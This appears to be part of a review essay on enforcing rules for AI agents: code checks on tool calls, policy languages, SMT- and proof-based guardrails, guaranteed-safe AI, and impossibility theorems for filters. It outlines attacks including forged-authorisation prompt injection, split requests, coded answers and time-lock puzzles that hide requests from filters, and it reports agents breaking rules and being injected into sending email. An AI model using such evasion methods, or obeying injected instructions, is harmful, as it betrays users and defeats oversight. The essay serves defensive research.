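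The 74% figure doesn't apply to safety requirements in general. The team chose the airline and car benchmarks because their rules were already verifiable, and asked for verifiable rules when generating the medical ones. The benchmarks it set aside contained most of the vague goals, such as refusing unsafe requests. The team also judged which rules were enforceable, though it wrote working checks for most of them.

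The 33 requirements that resisted were mainly of four kinds:

- Style, such as keeping a neutral tone.
- Truthfulness, such as giving no information that the user or the tools did not provide.
- Procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before the details of the trip.
- Common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

Developers can sometimes replace an imprecise requirement with a more precise one. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule because it requires something different from the original, but a customer who writes "I'd like my money back" would get nothing.

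### The effect on violations and completed tasks

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks. The full rules were in the agent's prompt in both cases.

| Test and model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
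| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

(For another 10% of the τ²-Bench tasks with GPT-5, the team couldn't tell whether a violation had occurred.)

With the checks on, there were no violations in any test. This was certain because the team used the same checks to block violations and to count them. CAR-bench's own score for following the rules is more independent evidence, though it relies partly on a language model as judge, and it rose from 83% to 97%.

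Completion rates rose in all four comparisons, but the two gains on τ²-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. The team attributes the increases to blocked calls returning an error message that identifies the broken rule, so the agent can try something permitted. The rules also forbid actions that a correct solution rarely needs, which probably explains why these checks didn't reduce utility the way CaMeL's policies did.

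The medical agent had checks for only 23 of its 34 enforceable requirements. Ten of the remaining 11 needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

### Two policy languages

Developers can write checks in any programming language, but a policy language makes them easier to read and compare. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a language for privileges, meaning which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. In simplified form, one rule is

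allow send_slack_msg when to = alice.

This rule lets the agent send workplace messages only to Alice. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a language for rules that apply while an agent runs. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
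check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any money transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm.

Someone still has to program the condition, and how they do it determines what happens in cases they didn't foresee. In one test, a robot arm could pour water only into objects on a list, such as houseplants, so it would not pour into anything the programmer had forgotten to list. A check that searches code for known dangerous commands has the opposite weakness, because it lets through any dangerous command the programmer forgot to include.

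With handwritten rules, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action by the robot arm in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. This shows that AgentSpec can express useful rules. But Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result is little evidence of how well the rules would work against new hazards.

### What a proof about the rules covers

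A check on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a record of the system's state. Suppose an agent may pay out 500 yuan a day, has already paid 350 and asks to pay another 300. Each payment is under the limit, but the total would be 650, so the guardrail blocks the second payment.

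The system checks requested actions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. It gives the solver the current state, the requested action and the rules, and blocks the action if they contradict one another.

Wu and colleagues prove that if an agent starts in a state that obeys the rules, every state it reaches will also obey them. A blocked action leaves the state unchanged, and an allowed action leads to another state that obeys the rules, so this holds after any number of steps.

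The proof assumes that every action goes through the solver, that nobody can alter the rules or the recorded state, and that the logical description of an action includes everything the action does. The description must also fix every relevant value, because the solver only checks whether some set of values would satisfy the rules. If a payment in dollars left the exchange rate open, the solver could pick a rate that kept the total under the limit and approve the payment. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the proof covers only the written rules, so an agent can still do harm that no rule mentions.

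They tested the system on 90 sequences of their own: 30 split payments, 30 attempts to change the limit or gain privileges, and 30 legitimate payments. It classified every sequence correctly with five models, while a sixth produced no valid runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

Every attack in the test broke a written rule, so the perfect score shows that the software worked as designed, not that the rules were complete. The simple access-control system used for comparison let many split payments through because it kept no running total. A few lines of ordinary code to add up the payments would have stopped them too.

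Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a similar gate for financial agents. An AI system called Aristotle would translate a firm's policies from English into the language of the proof assistant Lean, and an action would go ahead only if Lean could prove that it complied. The paper reports no experiment, so it has no direct evidence for its claim that firms would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations." Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access control.

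One of the paper's sample policies forbids trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Suppose a firm has $10 million available and its agent wants to make five trades of $900,000. All five are allowed if the limit applies to each trade, but the second breaks the limit if it applies to the day's total. Lean would accept and perfectly enforce either version.

Rashie points out that Lean's error messages help Aristotle correct its mistakes. This works well for mathematical proofs, where the statement to be proved is fixed in advance. But when a policy is translated, the statement itself may be wrong, and Lean has nothing to compare it with. Rashie identifies translation as the main vulnerability and proposes a trial period in which the firm compares the system's verdicts with human compliance reviews.

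### Who writes the rules?

When a language model writes the policy, its errors can let hazards through or flag safe actions. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules. For the robot arm, 95.6% of the cases the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71.0% of the hazardous cases. The rules for code caught 87.3% of risky programs, and the rules for driving prevented traffic violations in five of eight scenarios.

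Newer models would probably do better. But an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can use that gap repeatedly, however reliably the software enforces the rule.

Progent has a model write a new policy for each request. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a policy based only on the user's request and the list of tools cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. Letting the model update the policy during the task lowered it to 1.0%. But updates are riskier because the model may read hostile text while writing them.

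Shi and colleagues limit this risk with an SMT solver. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an update from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. Progent can restrict messages to Alice without asking, but it needs approval before it adds permission to send email. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow unless the user, or a setting the user has chosen, approves.

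In the main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every such request automatically to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies, not the solver's guarantee. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter out malicious instructions. That objection seems to concern a version without the solver, and it is much weaker if a careful person reviews each request. But the solver only compares policies with one another, so it can't detect whether the first policy was too broad.

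People also make mistakes when they write rules. The check for cancelled bookings tests whether a flight has departed, not whether the customer flew on it, so it would wrongly refuse some cancellations from customers who missed their flight. An airline can find such an error by testing the rule on past bookings, and then has to correct it only once. A policy that a model writes for a single request usually gets no such review. Progent lets organisations combine the two approaches, since policies written for a task can't override an organisation's own prohibitions.

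### When the harm is in the words

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the central problems have precise definitions. Even robustness to small changes in an image, where the attacker's limits and success are both easy to define, remains largely unsolved after a decade. For jailbreaks, "harmful" has no formal definition and the attacker may write anything.

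Letting a language model judge harm instead can make an evaluation circular. A defence that rejected everything the same judge flagged would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed a lot of harmful content.

Rando and colleagues point out that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. A rule that examined each answer separately could then pass all of them. These difficulties complicate the view that preventing jailbreaks is easier than classifying images because a model only has to avoid certain content in every context.

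Their argument is convincing for open conversation but weaker for agents with tools. They accept that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that a test can directly measure whether it succeeded. Attacks can still vary without limit, but a check on tool calls doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. Such checks also fit their advice to work on formal, well-defined parts of the problem.

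Tools have to be narrow enough for rules to constrain them usefully. If one tool runs any program the agent writes, checking its use requires predicting what the program will do, which no method can do for every program. Narrower tools can reduce violations even without checks. When Hong and colleagues replaced two general tools for web requests in the medical benchmark with eight specific ones, the share of tasks with a violation fell from 39% to 23%. Task completion also fell, from 64% to 59%, but adding the checks raised it to 67%.

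Like the agent designs that restrict tool calls, these checks can't stop an agent from giving false information. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. An airline could limit its chatbot to prewritten answers about refunds, and a program could enforce that limit. For questions that nobody anticipated, the chatbot would have to decline, or a model or a person would have to judge whether its answer was right.

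## Could a whole AI system be proved safe?

Rules such as the airline's check one action at a time and don't cover what happens in the world afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs about those consequences too. They argue that testing can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three parts:

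- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

### A water tank

Suppose an AI system controls the inlet valve of a water tank 10 metres deep. In the world model, an open valve raises the level by at most 0.2 metres a minute, a closed valve lets nothing in, and customers may draw off any amount. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. A simple controller measures the level once a minute and, if the level is above 9.8 metres, keeps the valve shut for the next minute, whatever the AI requests.

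The proof has two cases. If the level is 9.8 metres or less, it can't pass 10 metres within a minute. If the level is higher, the valve is shut and the level can't rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 metres therefore never overflows. The proof holds even if an attacker takes over the AI, because it makes no assumption about what the AI requests. It also covers every pattern of demand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling unpredictable human behaviour the same way, by allowing for every possibility.

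The tank can still overflow if the valve sticks, because the world model leaves that out. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each of *n* steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million per minute, that is only 59% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong and having a backup ready, such as a drain that opens if the water rises while the valve should be shut.

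"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses are at level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the tester can calculate how much remains unchecked.

### What the British programme has changed

In early 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published a plan to develop this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

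In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed new machine learning. ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon by default. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple in 2026, and ARIA announced a shift towards applications on its *Safeguarded AI* page.

Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

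So far, the programme has mainly produced funded research. Ammann's plan names no deployed system that the programme has proved safe. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code on Android devices and software that contains AI agents. Ammann's main precedent is an American programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. That result is encouraging for the software around an AI system, but it is much less than a proof about everything the AI might cause.

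### Does the proof cover the world?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers proved that the software on NASA's Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs, but the proof did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. Eliminating every software failure would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

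Biology is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and verifies that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one simplified cell for 20 minutes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the task as needing "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

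A commenter on Dickson's post replied that a DNA synthesiser could be proved unable to make certain pathogens without anyone simulating a body. The commenter is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues list such a machine among their early goals. But their screening example covers any sequence that could be used to harm human health, and a list of pathogens can't include ones that nobody has described yet, so Dickson's objection is fair when applied to that example.

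Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that an unreliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Both replies are sound. They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. A guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

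Specifying what to prove is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. Dickson adds that even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. One partial solution is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each component. For example, engineers can define a collision even if they can't define correct recognition of a pedestrian.

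Finally, Dickson asks how a customer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using online. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) partly answers this by using a sealed hardware environment to produce evidence that a named guardrail ran. But the guardrail can still make mistakes, and because its code has to be public, a dishonest developer can look for ways past it.

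### Cheaper proofs, same specifications

AI has made proofs much easier to find. Ammann cites a 2025 paper on a system that reached Olympiad level in formal mathematics, and AI has since gone well beyond that. People don't need to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a separate program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. It is less certain how much AI will help with large production software. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with its size, and ARIA's eight projects are meant to test how far AI can change that.

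Speeding up proofs would not shorten the work on the world model and specification. Suppose verifying a system takes 10 weeks for the model and specification and 90 weeks for the proof. If AI makes the proof 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 weeks to 10.9, and the model and specification take up 92% of it. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", and part of the programme is developing ways for people to audit them.

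The water tank example shows why a better prover would not solve this. A controller that keeps the tank empty meets the specification. If the designers add a requirement that the level never fall below 2 metres, no controller can comply, because customers in the world model can draw off any amount. An AI could point out both problems and suggest new wording, but someone would still have to decide how much demand to plan for and how often a shortage is acceptable.

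### Does Gödel's theorem rule out robust guardrails?

Some researchers argue that certain guarantees are impossible, however easy proofs become to produce. In June 2026, NIST announced that one of its scientists had proved that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of consistent rules can prove every mathematical truth.

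Vassilev first argues that a policy must forbid infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one that is also forbidden. The main proof then considers statements of the form

"every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n*".

Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose a checker could prove it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such a prompt, and print it. Storing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the program would be shorter than *n*, and printing the prompt would contradict the statement. So no checker can prove the statement for any forbidden prompt when *n* is large.

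This argument is about the lengths of programs, but a guardrail can block prompts without measuring those lengths. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "hibiscus". It forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a simple text search blocks them all. Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow.

Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length. In one of its two cases, the statement is false for every forbidden prompt, so a checker's failure to prove it is not a defect.

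NIST's headline may still be true of policies that depend on meaning. The evidence is experimental and includes successful adaptive attacks on published defences.

### Codes and split requests

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. If programs and memory are unlimited, then no filter can correctly classify every program a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real computers, but point out that detecting malware is hard in practice too.

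Their next argument covers answers of limited length. They assume that the model can encode its answer in any way the user asks, and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. Suppose a model must not reveal how a novel ends, but a user has told it to write "The weather is fine" to mean "The butler did it". Any harmless sentence could stand for a forbidden one in some code, so a filter that has to block every answer the user might decode into something forbidden must block every answer or none.

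The argument is valid, but its standard is so strict that it would forbid a weather report because someone might have a code for it. A filter that also checked the user's request might detect the code being set up. Glukhov and colleagues do not prove that filtering requests is impossible, though they note that a user could write instructions so complicated that only running them would reveal the result.

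Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that works even if a filter judges each answer perfectly. A user requests individually harmless parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, then puts them together. The user has to know how the parts fit, which excludes some attackers. This is the most practical of their three arguments because it requires neither an unlimited computer nor a secret code. They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on measures such as controlling access and monitoring users.

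### Hiding a request in a puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show how cryptography could hide a harmful request from a filter. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard puzzle, the solver squares a number *r* a total of *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

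answer = *r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*.

The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give *n*. With *n* = 33, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver has to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* and *t* are enormous, so the solver has to do vastly more work than the maker.

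The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer. The result looks like random digits, which the attacker uses to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

The proof assumes that such puzzles are secure, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but reply that seemingly artificial weaknesses have led to real losses before, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

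Their theorem supports the claim that for some models no fast prompt filter works. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. The result should worry anyone who uses a model they have reason to distrust, but it doesn't show that ordinary models are vulnerable in this way.

A filter that reads the model's reply doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because the model has already done so. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about such filters, but it assumes that the harm in the reply is also hidden behind a puzzle. They note that such filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

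### When true and false claims look the same

Suppose an agent reads an email that requests a refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check this, it sees the same text whether the approval is real or forged. Let *p* be the probability that it pays. It wrongly pays a forged request with probability *p* and wrongly refuses a real one with probability 1 − *p*, so

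*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

and at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove this for any action and any way of deciding. The theorem applies only if the agent can't tell the two situations apart. If it could look up the approval in a trusted database, for example, the problem would disappear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision. That prediction is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

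They also attacked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had requested a task that did not involve sending email, such as a summary, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent one anyway. Emails that falsely claimed authorisation succeeded in one of 150 scenarios. An adaptive attacker with up to 45 attempts per scenario succeeded in 145 of the 150, most often by forging an earlier message from the user.

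The assistant had instructions to send emails without asking the user whenever it judged this appropriate, which made the attacks easier. An agent like CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading any email, would have had no step in that plan for sending one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent this way also makes it ignore genuine approvals.

### Why narrower proofs survive

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) explains what these limits leave possible. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some procedure can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. This is because a perfect filter would itself be such a procedure. If no such procedure exists, a filter can still block everything forbidden, but it will also block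 infinitely many permitted texts.

Checking a program's actions as it runs is easier than predicting them from its code. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever make a payment. But a monitor that checks each action just before it happens can stop the program when it is about to pay. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no errors if the harmful actions are on a fixed list and the monitor can observe and stop every action.

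The property "untrusted text cannot trigger a payment" is of this kind. Just before each payment, software checks the labels that record where the data behind it came from, and blocks the payment if any of that data is untrusted. No procedure can always tell whether text is malicious, but this check doesn't need to. An attacker can't get around it by splitting or encoding a request, because the data keeps its label.

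But the software also refuses payments based on genuine bills that it can't verify. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's equation, it sets *p* to zero, so it never pays a forged request and always refuses a real one that looks the same. The impossibility results rule out avoiding both errors, and the proof guarantees only that the software avoids the first.

Amer and colleagues warn that blocking too much can also be dangerous, for example if a filter withholds a warning that someone needs. They point out that their theorem counts errors over all possible texts and sets no minimum on how often a filter errs in ordinary use. A filter that is imperfect in theory may still be accurate enough to be worth having.

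### NIST's advice and its limits

Based on Vassilev's work, NIST recommends that developers have red teams constantly look for new attacks, keep updating guardrails against the attacks they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The theorem doesn't support this advice, but the advice is still good because experiments have repeatedly found attacks that earlier tests missed.

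Stopping there would leave avoidable risks, though. An update comes after someone has found an attack, and some damage is permanent, since nobody can recall private records once they have leaked. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the expected loss each time someone uses a system:

expected loss ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*,

where *α* is the probability that the user is an attacker, *σ* the probability that the attacker succeeds, and *λ* the smallest loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, 10% of attacks succeed and each success costs at least $1 million, the expected loss is at least $10 per use, however rarely the filter makes mistakes with other users.

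Testing and updating can reduce *σ*, and limiting the damage reduces *λ*. An enforced rule can bring *σ* to zero for the action it covers, as long as its assumptions hold. Many such rules are easy to implement. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the requirements they examined, and they note that research on agent security rarely discusses such simple checks.

For requirements that depend on meaning, such as never giving harmful advice, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing "never" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker. They also recommend naming who reviews the mistakes. Continuous testing can then reveal when a system exceeds that rate, but it can't prove that the system would stay below it against a better attacker.
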